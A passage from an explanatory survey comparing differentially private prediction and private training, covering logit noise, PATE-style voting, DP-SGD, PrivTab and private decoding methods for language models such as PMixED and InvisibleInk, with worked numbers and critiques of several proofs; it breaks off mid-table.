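Private prediction uses up some of the owner's privacy budget each time the classifier answers. Private training uses the budget only once, but its noise affects every parameter. Most of the evidence favours private training for any service that must answer more than a few dozen queries.

### Adding noise to one model's logits

The simplest kind of private prediction trains one ordinary model and adds noise to its logits. For a linear classifier with a convex loss and inputs of length at most 1, one training record can move the logits by at most 2K/(Nλ), the bound given earlier. Here N is the number of training records, λ is the regularisation strength and K is the steepest slope of the loss.

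Van der Maaten and Hannun prove this by bounding how far the best parameters can shift when one record is replaced. Training minimises the average loss over the N records plus λ times a penalty on large parameters. Replacing a record swaps one of the N losses for another. Neither loss has a slope steeper than K, so the slope of the average changes by at most 2K/N. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction, so this change can move its lowest point by at most 2K/(Nλ). An input of length at most 1 cannot magnify the movement, so the logits also change by at most this amount.

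For the usual logistic loss with several classes, K is √2. With 60,000 training images and λ = 0.01, one record can move the logits by at most 0.0047. Even so, if the owner wants a total ε of 1 for 100 answers, each answer gets only 0.01, and with ten classes the method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 to every logit. Stronger regularisation would reduce the noise, but it would also shrink the parameters and therefore the differences between the logits.

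The owner can instead add noise to the parameters once and then publish the model, and the same proof applies. Under pure differential privacy, this puts about √D times as much noise on each logit as a single noisy answer would need, where D is the number of input features. For images of 784 pixels, adding noise to the parameters therefore becomes better after fewer than 30 answers.

The proof fails for deep networks because their loss is not convex. The loss has many low points, and replacing one record can lead training to a different one, with very different logits. The owner also cannot simply calculate the sensitivity, because that problem is NP-hard in general (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026, *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*), which means no one knows an efficient way to solve it.

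One attempt to extend the approach estimates the sensitivity from samples. In *On the Privacy Risks of Deploying Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yang, Gohari and Topcu (2021) did this for several neural networks and added Gaussian noise to the trained parameters. Membership inference fell to roughly 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, and the models lost less than 10% of their performance. However, the method gives a weaker guarantee, called random differential privacy, which holds only for records whose influence stays within the estimate. An unusual record may well exceed it. In *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) compute proven bounds instead of estimates, but so far only for a limited range of models.

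### Letting many models vote

Dwork and Feldman's voting method is a form of subsample-and-aggregate. For every query, each of T classifiers votes for one label, and the service returns a label with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the number of votes that label received. A larger β makes the service more likely to return the most popular label.

One record can affect only one classifier, so at worst it moves one vote from one label to another. This lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, which gives a pure guarantee of ε = 2β per answer. The classifiers can be of any type, including decision trees and deep networks, but the owner has to train all T of them and run them for every query.

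PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016, also relies on votes from models called teachers. In the version that Zhu and colleagues tested, the service adds Gaussian noise to each label's count and returns the label with the highest noisy count. PATE reduces the privacy loss in two ways.

First, the calculated privacy loss is smaller when the teachers agree. Suppose 250 teachers choose between two labels, and the noise added to each label's vote count has a standard deviation of 40.

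- If the vote is 240 to 10, the noise reverses the result about 24 times in a million. Moving one vote to the losing side raises that to about 28 in a million.
- If the vote is 130 to 120, the noise reverses the result 43.0% of the time, and moving one vote raises that to 44.4%.

Ordinary accounting assigns both answers the same privacy loss, ρ = 0.000625. A thousand such answers would have a total ε of about 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. PATE assigns much less to the first answer, because it would almost certainly have been the same without any one record. But PATE's total depends on the votes, and Zhu and colleagues note that this makes it hard to say in advance how many queries the budget will cover. Publishing the total can also reveal something about the private records.

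PATE also trains a student model, which can answer queries without adding to the privacy loss. The owner collects unlabelled public examples, has the teachers label them by noisy vote, and trains a new model on the results. This student never uses the private records directly, so everything it does is post-processing of a fixed number of private answers. The owner can publish the student or let it answer any number of queries. This turns private prediction into a form of private training, but it requires public examples that resemble the private ones.

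### Clipping gradients during training

DP-SGD, the most common method of private training, applies the same idea of clipping to each step of learning. A record's gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the loss on that record would change with each parameter. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a small batch of records and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. At each step of DP-SGD, the owner instead

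1. selects each record for the batch at random with probability q,
2. computes every selected record's gradient and shrinks it to length C if it is longer,
3. adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, and
4. divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the parameters.

Adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most C, and replacing one changes it by at most 2C. The bound holds for any network, convex or not, because it covers only one step, starting from parameters that are already private. The owner doesn't need to know how a record's influence would spread through the rest of training.

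The random choice of records also strengthens the guarantee, since a record has no effect on a step that leaves it out. If a step is ε-differentially private for the records in the batch, it is ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))-differentially private for the whole dataset, where q is the probability that a record is chosen. With ε = 1 and q = 0.01, this is about 0.017. The owner then adds up the privacy loss across steps, usually with the moments accountant or a more recent version of it.

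Bounded activation functions can make clipping less harmful. An activation function turns each unit's input into its output. The common ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged, so values can grow from layer to layer and produce large gradients, which clipping then shrinks. The gradient for a weight is the signal entering the weight multiplied by an error signal. A bounded activation such as tanh limits the first factor by keeping it between −1 and 1.

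Papernot and colleagues tried bounded activation functions called tempered sigmoids. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) quotes their accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, as 86.1% at ε = 2.7. Ordinary DP-SGD reached 84.2% at ε = 4 on a different network, so the activations may not account for the whole difference. The privacy guarantee still comes from the clipping and the noise, not from the bounded activations.

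### The comparison in 2020

Van der Maaten and Hannun ran what they described as the first empirical comparison of private training and private prediction. They tested five methods with linear models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ran every experiment 100 times. One private prediction method added noise to the logits, and the other had 256 models vote. The three private training methods were adding noise to the finished parameters, adding a random term to the training objective (objective perturbation), and DP-SGD.

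Noise on the logits did poorly throughout, and voting did better. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, voting was the best private prediction method for small numbers of queries, but objective perturbation was more accurate from about 80 queries. With δ = 10⁻⁵, objective perturbation and DP-SGD were at least as accurate as voting for any number of queries. Voting compared best when training data was scarce. In a test with up to a million digits, objective perturbation and noisy parameters gained more from the extra data, because the noise they need shrinks as the training set grows.

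For deep networks, the comparison covered only voting and DP-SGD, tested on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD became more accurate than a vote among 16 models at about 5 queries. Neither method was accurate. The same network without privacy classified 86.6% of the test images correctly, and even at ε = 5 the best private model did at least 30% worse.

The crossover points of 80 and 5 look very different, but they reflect the number of models. Van der Maaten and Hannun set β = ε/B for a total of B answers. When all T models agree on one of ten labels, the service returns that label with probability

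e^(T/B) / (e^(T/B) + 9)

at ε = 1. With 256 models and 80 queries, or 16 models and 5 queries, T/B is 3.2 and the probability is 73%. So at both crossover points, more than a quarter of the answers would be wrong even if every model were right. More models would raise this limit, but each would have less data to learn from.

These results also slightly favour voting. The calculation sets β = ε/B, which treats the privacy loss from each answer as β, but the loss can be up to 2β because moving a vote changes two counts. Correcting this with the same numbers of models would put the crossover between 40 and 50 queries on MNIST and at about 3 on CIFAR-10.

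They introduced a bias in the other direction by not counting the privacy loss from choosing settings such as C and λ. They also suggested that voting might do better with accounting like PATE's, but they didn't test this.

### Private training in 2025 and 2026

Private training has improved considerably since then. Zhu and colleagues quote a best accuracy of 72.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for models trained without real public images. A model first trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, reached 94.7% at the same ε, but its guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images.

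Accuracy on harder tasks remains low without public data. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) describes a private training method whose model classified 38.1% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 32.4% for an earlier DP-SGD model. Training took 8.5 days on eight H100 processors, while the earlier model took four days on 32 of them.

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) still calls DP-SGD the state of the art in private training and notes that Google and Meta use it. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes Google's largest published example, a language model with a billion parameters trained from scratch with DP-SGD on the same data as an earlier Google model. When it was released, no larger open-weight language model had been trained privately from scratch. The model's guarantee is ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

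DP-SGD coped with so many parameters here by using very large batches. The noise in each entry had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clip bound. Across a billion entries, the noise had a total length of about 19,000 times the clip bound, whereas one record's contribution was at most as long as the clip bound itself. But each batch had about 518,000 records, and dividing by that number reduced the noise to about 4% of the clip bound. With the same noise and a batch of 1,000, it would be about 19 times the clip bound and would overwhelm the average gradient. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips.

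Private training still reduced accuracy substantially. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1, while Google's non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 61.0. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, they scored 11.2 and 39.8 respectively. The VaultGemma Team compare VaultGemma's overall ability to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

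They also tested memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested sometimes did. This is encouraging, but the formal guarantee covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mix could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies, the general conversion weakens the guarantee to ε = 14.

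No one appears to have repeated the whole 2020 comparison with current methods. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) cites that comparison as evidence that private prediction performs worse, and adds that audits have found such methods' privacy analyses to be loose. Ghitu and Wicker also say that private prediction performs worse.

The experiment closest to a repeat of the 2020 study is by Zhu and colleagues, who tested PATE-style voting on six datasets of tables, images and text. They used more accurate privacy accounting than the 2020 study and chose the best number of models for each case without counting the privacy loss from that choice. The total guarantee was equivalent to ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Accuracy fell to random guessing on all six datasets as the number of queries grew, though it was tolerable for small numbers of queries on the easier tasks. They took DP-SGD's accuracy from other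 work instead of running it themselves, so the experiment shows the limits of voting but doesn't establish a new crossover point.

Their own method answers far more queries, but it satisfies PAC privacy rather than differential privacy. PAC privacy limits what an attacker can learn on average when the owner picks the training set at random from a known collection. They matched the noise to how much the answers vary across that collection, and reached 87.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They could answer a million queries while keeping membership inference success below 51.1%. They describe this as matching ε = 0.04, but only the limits on membership inference match. Differential privacy also protects unusual datasets that the random choice would never produce.

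Training a student model also improved accuracy in their experiment. They used private answers to label 210,000 public images, kept the 40% of labels they were most confident in, and trained a student on those. The student reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.8% for the private answers.

### Randomising the softmax during training

A method that Rao and colleagues proposed in July 2026 bounds outputs during training instead of gradients. It needs no clipping because the softmax already turns the logits into probabilities. If a and b are any two lists of probabilities, the squared distance between them is

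Σ(aₖ − bₖ)² = Σaₖ² + Σbₖ² − 2Σaₖbₖ ≤ 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

The limit holds for any architecture and any number of classes. Two outputs reach it when the network is certain of a different class in each.

At each training step, the network computes a list of probabilities g for every image in a random batch. The method then replaces g with a random list drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters r·g + α. The loss depends on the probability this random list gives the true label. A larger r keeps the random list closer to g, and a larger α pulls it towards equal probabilities.

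Rao and colleagues used α = 3, and their proof requires r to be smaller than α. With ten classes and r = 1, even when a network is certain of its answer, the random list gives the predicted class 13% on average and every other class about 10%. Training can still make progress because, as they prove, the randomness leaves the average direction of each gradient with respect to the logits unchanged. It only makes the gradient smaller, so a higher learning rate can compensate.

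The method protects only the input part of a record. For a chest X-ray, it aims to hide the image but treats the diagnosis as public, whereas DP-SGD protects both. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ were:

| Method | What it aims to protect | Stated ε = 1 | Stated ε = 4 | Stated ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, results from 2022 | Images and labels | 56.4% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Dirichlet method | Images only | 83.0% | 88.2% | 88.6% |

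Their network reached 92.4% without privacy. The method was also about twice as fast as DP-SGD, because it doesn't have to clip a separate gradient for each image. The DP-SGD results are not the best available, since Zhu and colleagues quote a much higher 72.3% for ε = 1.

More seriously, the proof does not establish a guarantee for the trained weights. It treats each weight update as post-processing of the random probabilities, but computing the update also requires the original image. In a linear classifier, for example, an image's gradient consists of error terms multiplied by the image. Suppose the owner trains such a classifier on 100 images of 784 pixels, and an attacker knows the starting weights. The total change in the weights for each class is then a weighted sum of those 100 images. Training on one more image normally adds a component that no weighted sum of the others could produce.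 The attacker can therefore tell from the weights whether training used that image, however random the probabilities were.

A second difficulty is that the networks in the experiments used batch normalisation, which adjusts the values for each image according to the other images in the batch. One image can therefore change the probabilities for all the others, but the sensitivity bound covers only the change in that image's own probabilities. The accuracies in the table are therefore not evidence of what private training can achieve at those values of ε.

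### Adding noise once, inside the model

A more recent method adds noise where the private records enter the model, so everything afterwards is post-processing. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) built PrivTab, a network that learns from a table of labelled records in its input without changing its weights. They trained it on millions of simulated tables, so its weights contain no private information. Given a real table, PrivTab produces a noisy summary and then answers every query from that summary alone.

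It produces the summary with attention, an operation that computes weighted sums over the rows of the table. In ordinary attention the weights have to add up to 1, so changing one row changes the weight of every other row. PrivTab instead gives each row a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on no other private row, and multiplies it by a vector of length at most 1. Replacing a row therefore moves each sum by at most 2. With 128 summary vectors, H parallel sums for each and three layers that read the table, the noise needs a standard deviation of

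σ = 2√(3 · 128 · H) / μ,

where μ states the privacy level. A guarantee of μ means that neighbouring datasets are no easier to tell apart than two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by μ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, a μ of 0.1 corresponds to an ε of about 0.34, and a μ of 0.4 to about 1.6.

The noise does not depend on the number of rows, so patterns that many rows share stand out more clearly in a larger table. The noise was also present throughout the network's training on simulated tables, so the network learned to allow for it when estimating probabilities.

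Alrawajfeh and colleagues compared PrivTab with two privately trained models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, on 33 public datasets at values of μ from 0.05 to 1.6. PrivTab was more accurate when μ was 0.4 or lower. The neural network matched it under weaker guarantees. PrivTab's lead over the neural network was largest on small datasets. PrivTab learned from a dataset in about 10 milliseconds, while the other two took minutes. Over the whole benchmark, PrivTab used 30 seconds of GPU time, the neural network 130 hours and the logistic regression 400 hours. Much of that difference arose because private training needs a new run for every dataset and privacy level, with a private search for a good learning rate before each run.

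The main comparison scaled the columns of each table using exact averages and spreads from the private data, which a real service could not do without further privacy loss. PrivTab still ranked highest overall in a separate test on five datasets that counted this loss towards a total μ of 0.4. PrivTab only handles classification, and its guarantee assumes that each person appears in one row.

### Choosing between the methods

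The table below compares the methods for which a valid proof exists.

| Method | Privacy cost of further queries | What the owner can publish | Main requirements | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on one model's logits | Grows with every query | Noisy answers | A convex loss, a linear model and many records | One ordinary training run |
| Voting | Grows with every query, though PATE charges less when votes agree | Noisy answers | Enough records to train many separate models | Many training runs, and many models to run for each query |
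| PATE with a student | None once the student has its labels | The student model | As for voting, plus similar public examples | As for voting during labelling, then one model |
| DP-SGD | None | The model's weights | Many records and large batches | One slow training run for each privacy level, plus private tuning |
| PrivTab | None | The noisy summary and the model | A table with up to 120 features and 10 classes | Milliseconds after pretraining on simulated data |

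Voting suits an owner who needs only a few dozen answers, or who uses a type of model that DP-SGD cannot train, such as decision trees. It also works better than private training on a small dataset, as long as each part has enough records to learn from. If similar public examples are available, a student model is usually worth the extra training run, because it removes the limit on queries. PrivTab's results suggest trying it first for tables of modest size.

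DP-SGD is the usual choice when there are many records and no limit on queries, and an owner who wants to publish an image classifier but has no public images has little alternative. The accuracy of DP-SGD depends heavily on whether the model can first learn from public data. Adding noise to a single model's logits makes sense only if the model is linear and strongly regularised and will answer only a few queries.

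Large language models can strengthen the case for private prediction. Zhu and colleagues observe that making the weights of such models private is often impractical, and that users usually receive only generated text.

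## How is logit clipping used when a language model writes from private records?

When a language model writes from private records, each token is a separate private answer, and a page of text contains several hundred tokens. The owner of the records therefore needs to tightly limit how much one record can change each token's probability, without spoiling the text. The first methods limited the probabilities themselves, and later methods clipped the logits.

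### Mixing with random tokens

Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, left the trained model unchanged and altered only the distribution from which it draws each token. If q is the model's own distribution, they sampled from

q′ = λq + (1 − λ)u,

where u gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. In effect, the service follows the model with probability λ and otherwise picks any token at random.

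With V tokens in the vocabulary, no token's probability can fall below (1 − λ)/V or rise above λ + (1 − λ)/V. These limits hold whatever the training data, so their ratio bounds the privacy loss. For N tokens,

ε = N · ln( (1 + (V − 1)λ) / (1 − λ) ).

A larger vocabulary lowers the minimum probability of each token, which raises ε. The model in their experiment had a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so at λ = 0.5 each generated token has an ε of 11.9. Lowering that to 1 would require a λ of about 0.00001, and the service would then pick tokens uniformly at random 99.999% of the time.

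The researchers asked the model to fill in hidden words in 125,000 passages from its own training data and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among. Perplexity rose by more than 40% at ε of 60 or below. At 50 it was about 350% higher, and they called the model unusable. They considered the privacy reasonable at higher values, but at ε of 65 the guarantee lets an output's probability change by a factor of e^65, which is more than 10²⁸ and too large to rule anything out. The formula also implies that these ε values cover only about five tokens per passage.

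The method degrades the text this much for two reasons. A single model contains all the private data, so averaging cannot dilute one record's influence, and the random tokens that hide the record are nearly always wrong.

### Staying close to a public model

PMixED, short for Private Mixing of Ensemble Distributions, changes both features. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, used many private models instead of one, and mixed each with a public language model instead of random tokens. The method works as follows:

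1. The owner divides the private texts into m parts and fine-tunes a copy of the public model on each part.
2. For each new token, every copy produces a distribution pᵢ and the public model produces p₀.
3. For each copy, the owner finds the largest weight λᵢ at which the mixture λᵢpᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)p₀ stays within a set Rényi divergence of p₀, in both directions.
4. The owner averages the mixtures and draws the token from the result.

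The weight is close to 1 where a copy agrees with the public model and small where it disagrees strongly. If the limit at order α is βα, Flemings and colleagues state that removing one copy changes the final distribution by a divergence of at most

ln( (m − 1 + e^(4βα(α−1))) / m ) / (α − 1).

More copies lower this value, so each can differ further from the public model for the same guarantee.

In their main experiment, they generated 1,024 predictions with 80 copies, at order 3, ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If all 80 copies took part each time, the formula would let each mixture diverge from the public model by about 0.038. Even if the private copy was certain of a token, the token's probability could then rise only from 50% to about 58%, or from 1% to about 2.3%. They instead picked each copy with a probability of 3% for every token. This sampling strengthens the guarantee and so permits a larger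 divergence, but it leaves only two or three copies to average.

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the public model had a perplexity of 38.6 and an ordinary fine-tuned model had 25.1. PMixED reached 32.0, about halfway between the two and about 1 point better than DP-SGD. The comparison somewhat favours DP-SGD, because its guarantee covered one training example, while PMixED's covers a whole part of the collection.

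However, the proof has a gap. It applies a kind of triangle inequality to two divergences at order 3, but that inequality also needs limits at higher orders, which the method does not set. Suppose the public model gives a word a probability of one in a billion. The limit allows one copy to raise this to about 4 in 10 million and the other 79 to lower it to about 1 in 10 trillion. Removing the one copy then changes the final distribution by a divergence of about 1.3, whereas the theorem's bound is 0.002. Such a case may be rare in practice, but a guarantee has to cover it. Limiting the divergence at every order would close the gap but would require smaller weights.

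PMixED also has to divide its privacy budget by the number of tokens in advance. When the budget has to cover 100,000 tokens, the weights become so small that PMixED's perplexity equals the public model's. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) proposed a version called AdaPMixED, which counts the privacy loss after each token instead. The owner has every copy's distribution, so they can calculate how much the average would have changed without each copy and count only the largest change. Before each token, a noisy test also compares the private copies with the public model. If they differ too much, the public model generates the token.

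Over 9,728 predictions on WikiText-103, the two versions compared as follows:

| Method | ε | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PMixED | 4.40 | 38.1 |
| PMixED with the noisy test | 4.14 | 38.2 |
| AdaPMixED without the noisy test | 0.96 | 31.4 |
| AdaPMixED | 0.92 | 31.8 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the privacy accounting. The noisy test reduces privacy loss only slightly, and it discards private information where the private copies would contribute most. For about 100,000 predictions, AdaPMixED had an ε of 5.25 and a perplexity about 2.5 points lower than DP-SGD at ε = 8.

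The two values of ε differ in meaning because DP-SGD's holds for any dataset, while AdaPMixED's, like PATE's, depends on the private data. The owner would therefore have to add noise to AdaPMixED's value before publishing it. Even stopping when that value reaches a limit reveals something about the texts.

### Clipping the logits of many prompts

Amin and colleagues needed no fine-tuning. They put each private text in a prompt that asked the model to write something similar, and combined the logits from a batch of such prompts. Ordinary clipping to the range from −C to C wastes much of that range, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They therefore moved the highest logit to C first:

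clip(z)ᵢ = max( −C, zᵢ − maxⱼ zⱼ + C ).

Suppose C is 10 and three tokens have logits of 25, 22 and 4. Ordinary clipping turns these into 10, 10 and 4, so the first two tokens become equally likely. The recentred version gives 10, 7 and −10, which keeps the difference between the two best tokens and raises the third by only 1 relative to them. In tests, ordinary clipping needed a C at least twice as large to distort the probabilities as little. Since ρ is proportional to C², halving C cuts the privacy loss to a quarter.

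The whole algorithm has six steps:

1. The owner divides the prompts into separate batches of about m.
2. For the next token, the model runs on every prompt in a batch, each followed by the text written so far. It also runs on a public prompt that contains no private text.
3. The owner averages the private probabilities, adds up their absolute differences from the public ones, and adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to this distance.
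4. If the noisy distance is below a threshold, which has noise of its own, the model draws the token from the public distribution.
5. Otherwise, the owner clips and averages the private logits, and the model draws the token from them at temperature T. This counts as one private token, and the threshold gets fresh noise.
6. The batch produces one text after another until it has used r private tokens.

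The published pseudocode checks the count in the last step only between texts, so an implementation needs a further check after every private token.

When neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one prompt, the privacy theorem gives

ρ = r · ( C²/(2m²T²) + 2/(m²σ²) ).

The first term is the privacy loss from sampling a token when one prompt can change each averaged logit by at most C/m. The second is the privacy loss from the comparison with the public prompt. Public tokens do not appear in the formula because the sparse vector technique compares a series of noisy values with a noisy threshold, and only those that exceed it add to the privacy loss. Because each prompt belongs to one batch, ρ for the whole synthetic collection is the same as for a single batch.

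With m = 250, C = 10 and T = 2, sampling each private token adds 0.0002 to ρ. At δ = 10⁻⁶ and without the comparison, each batch could produce about 87 private tokens for ε = 1 and about 6,800 for ε = 10. If σ is 0.4, the comparison adds another 0.0002 for each private token, so it reduces the total privacy loss only when more than half of the tokens are public.

Structured text easily meets that condition because much of it is punctuation and field names. Amin and colleagues generated film records in JSON, which is invalid if a single bracket is missing. At ε = 1 and a temperature of 2, the method without public tokens produced about 94 records, of which 81% were valid JSON. With public tokens and a high threshold, it produced 893 records, of which 96% were valid.

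They also generated news articles on four topics and gave 64 of them to another language model as examples. At ε = 1, that model classified real articles with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 84.7% when given 64 real examples and 24.8% when given none. With plenty of data, private fine-tuning still produced better training material for a classifier than private prediction did. With only 1,024 private articles, 16 synthetic examples from private prediction gave 80% accuracy, compared with 68% for 16 from a privately fine-tuned model.

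The paper's stated settings, C = 10 and T = 2, are hard to reconcile with valid JSON output. Clipping raises the logit of every nonsense token to at least −C, and Gemma, the model used in the experiments, has about 256,000 tokens. At these settings, each nonsense token is at least e^(−10) times as likely as the best token, so together they are at least 11 times as likely. The best token can therefore never have a probability above 8%. The experiments may have used a wider clipping range than the paper states, in which case the true ε would be higher.

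Vocabulary size doesn't appear in the formula for ρ, but it limits how small the clipping bound C can be. For the best token to reach a probability of 90% at T = 1, C has to be at least 7.3 for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 6.3 for one of 32,000.

### Clipping only what a record adds

Most of what determines a logit has nothing to do with the private record. A model knows without any patient's file that "the patient was" may precede "admitted" and not "seventeenth of". *InvisibleInk* takes this general knowledge from a public prompt and clips only the difference that the record makes. If φ₀ is the list of logits from the public prompt and φᵢ the list with record i, the combined logits are

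φ₀ + (1/m) · Σ clip(φᵢ − φ₀),

where the sum runs over the m records and the clipping forces each difference into the range from −C to C.

Suppose a model is writing a medical note. With only the public prompt, it gives "pain" a logit of 14, "angina" 9 and a nonsense token −5. Adding one patient's file changes these to 14.2, 12 and −5. At C = 1, even recentred clipping would turn the new logits into 1, −1 and −1, making "angina" and the nonsense token equally likely. Clipping the differences between the two sets of logits instead gives 14.2, 10 and −5. The file then raises the logit for "angina" by only 1 rather than 3, but the nonsense token remains very unlikely, so the text stays coherent.

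On medical notes, more than 95% of the differences between the private and public logits were within about 1 of zero, whereas clipping the logits themselves needed a C of about 8 for the same result. Clipping the differences also lowers the sensitivity from 2C/m to C/m when an empty string replaces a document, because the empty string produces exactly the public logits and so its difference is zero.

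The second part of the method restores top-k sampling, which breaks the guarantee when private logits determine the list of candidates. *InvisibleInk* builds the list from the public logits alone. If ℓ is the k-th highest public logit, the list contains every token whose public logit is at least

ℓ − 2C/m.

The margin is needed because one record can raise a token's combined logit by at most C/m and lower the cut-off for the top k by at most C/m. The enlarged list therefore includes every token that any single record could bring into the top k. In the experiments, with k = 100, it had only about 10 extra tokens. The list doesn't depend on the records, so using it adds no privacy loss.

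The margin covers only one record at a time. If every file in a batch mentions the same rare drug, its name may score very high in the combined logits, but the model still can't write it unless it ranks near the top 100 under the public prompt. This limits how much specialist vocabulary the private records can add.

For a text of up to N tokens, the theorem is

ρ = N · C² / (2m²T²).

This is the formula for plain clipping when a blank record contributes zero, and the improvement lies in how small C can be. The owner usually starts from the privacy budget and solves for C:

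C = m · T · √(2ρ/N).

With ε = 10, δ = 10⁻⁶, 500 tokens and a temperature of 1, the privacy budget ρ is about 1.35, which gives a clipping bound C of about 0.59 for 8 records and 7.4 for 100.

With plain clipping at C = 0.59, the best token is at most 3.2 times as likely as the worst. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the best token's probability cannot exceed about 0.01%, so the text is gibberish. At C = 7.4, the best token can be more than 2 million times as likely as the worst, which is enough for fluent text. Plain clipping therefore needs about 100 records for every text, or about 200 if neighbouring datasets differ by an empty string. Clipping the differences gives fluent text for any C, because at C = 0 it produces the public model's text.

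*InvisibleInk* gives the correct formula in its theorem, but in its practical recommendations it divides by the square root instead of multiplying by it. For 8 records, that error would make C about 109 and ρ more than 46,000.

### How much the private records add

The method falls back on the public model, so its text can be fluent even if the private records contributed nothing. The formula for C limits their contribution. If all the records favour one word and oppose another, they can change the odds between the two by a factor of at most e^(2C/T). For 500 tokens at ε = 10, this limit is about 2.8 with 7 records and nearly 100 with 31. At ε = 1, it is 1.12 with 7 records and 1.7 with 31.

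The experiments agree with this. The main one used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to write 1,000 imitations of hospital discharge summaries. The score was MAUVE, which measures how similar a collection of generated texts is to a collection of real ones, with 100% for a perfect match. All the private methods used δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Method | Private records per text | MAUVE at ε = 1 | MAUVE at ε = 10 |
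|---|---|---|---|
| Public prompt only | 0 | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| InvisibleInk | 7 | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| InvisibleInk | 31 | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| Amin and colleagues' method | 127 | no text | 70.1% |
| AdaPMixED | 7 | 58.8% | 59.2% |

At ε = 10, the private records add 3.4 points to the public prompt's score with 7 records and 6.4 with 31. At ε = 1, they bring no clear improvement, because the private scores are uncertain by more than a point. The public prompt is a demanding baseline, since it has an ε of zero and uses the best settings found for it. It is still the right baseline, because an owner who gains nothing over it has no reason to use the private records.

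The saving in computation is much clearer. At ε = 10, *InvisibleInk* scored about 71–74% with 8 to 16 runs of the model per token, while the method of Amin and colleagues needed 64 to 128 runs to score about 70–72%. This roughly eightfold saving may be an underestimate, because the experiment calculated the older method's privacy with half of its correct sensitivity. However, the older method's best score in the table is only 1.5 points above the public prompt, so *InvisibleInk* is reaching a modest standard with less computation.

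Small batches also matter when records are scarce, because each record can contribute to only one text. A second experiment used 1,013 case texts from the European Court of Human Rights. Batches of 127 would yield only seven or eight texts from the whole collection. With batches of 7, *InvisibleInk* could generate 100, and neither older method worked at that batch size.

The enlarged top-k list helped most with a large vocabulary. Llama 3.2, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, scored 76% with the list and 62% with the full vocabulary, using batches of 7 at ε = 10. TinyLlama, which has 32,000 tokens, scored 72% with the list and 65% without it. These gains come from discarding unlikely tokens, not from the private records.

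A third experiment generated 500 Yelp reviews at ε = 10 and trained a classifier on them to recognise 50 combinations of business type and star rating. Its accuracy on real reviews was 33.0% with *InvisibleInk*, which used 7 records per text, and 29.4% with Amin and colleagues' method, which used 127. However, the prompts named the business type and rating, and the comparison included no classifier trained on reviews generated from the public prompt alone, so much of this accuracy may come from what the model had already learned about restaurants and star ratings.

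The discharge summaries are a better test than Yelp reviews because the law keeps them out of language models' training data. AugPE, which uses only a model's finished texts and not its logits, scored well below *InvisibleInk* on the summaries. AugPE was competitive in preliminary tests on Yelp reviews, probably because public training data already contains many similar reviews.

These guarantees cover single records, so a patient with several discharge summaries in the collection has weaker protection. The person running the method also has to see every record in full and access the model's logits, which many commercial services do not provide. A later method groups similar records into a batch and replaces the average with a median, which can lower the privacy loss for the actual data.

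### Multiplying the predictions

*Private PoEtry* (2026) concerns a smaller task, in which a model answers a question after seeing between 4 and 25 private examples. It treats each example as an "expert" that assigns a probability to every answer, and multiplies these probabilities together. This is called a product of experts. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so the owner can clip each logarithm to the range from −γ to 0 and add them up. The model then draws answer y with probability proportional to

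exp( ε · s(y) / (2γ) ),

where s(y) is the sum for that answer. Replacing one example moves each sum by at most γ, so this is the exponential mechanism with a pure guarantee of ε for one answer. Averaging logits across prompts also gives a product of experts, with the temperature and the number of prompts setting the power to which each probability is raised.

The experiments used γ = 2, which raises any probability below 13.5% to 13.5%. At ε = 4, the factor ε/(2γ) is 1, so the model samples from the product of the clipped probabilities. The paper's formal definition of clipping contains an error. It replaces log-probabilities below −γ with 0, so code that followed it would treat the least likely answers as certain. The description of the experiments implies that these values are raised to −γ instead.

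The main alternative is noisy voting, which ignores how confident each prediction was. With 8 examples at ε = 4, the two methods had these accuracies on three text-classification tasks:

| Method | News topics | Types of entity | Types of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
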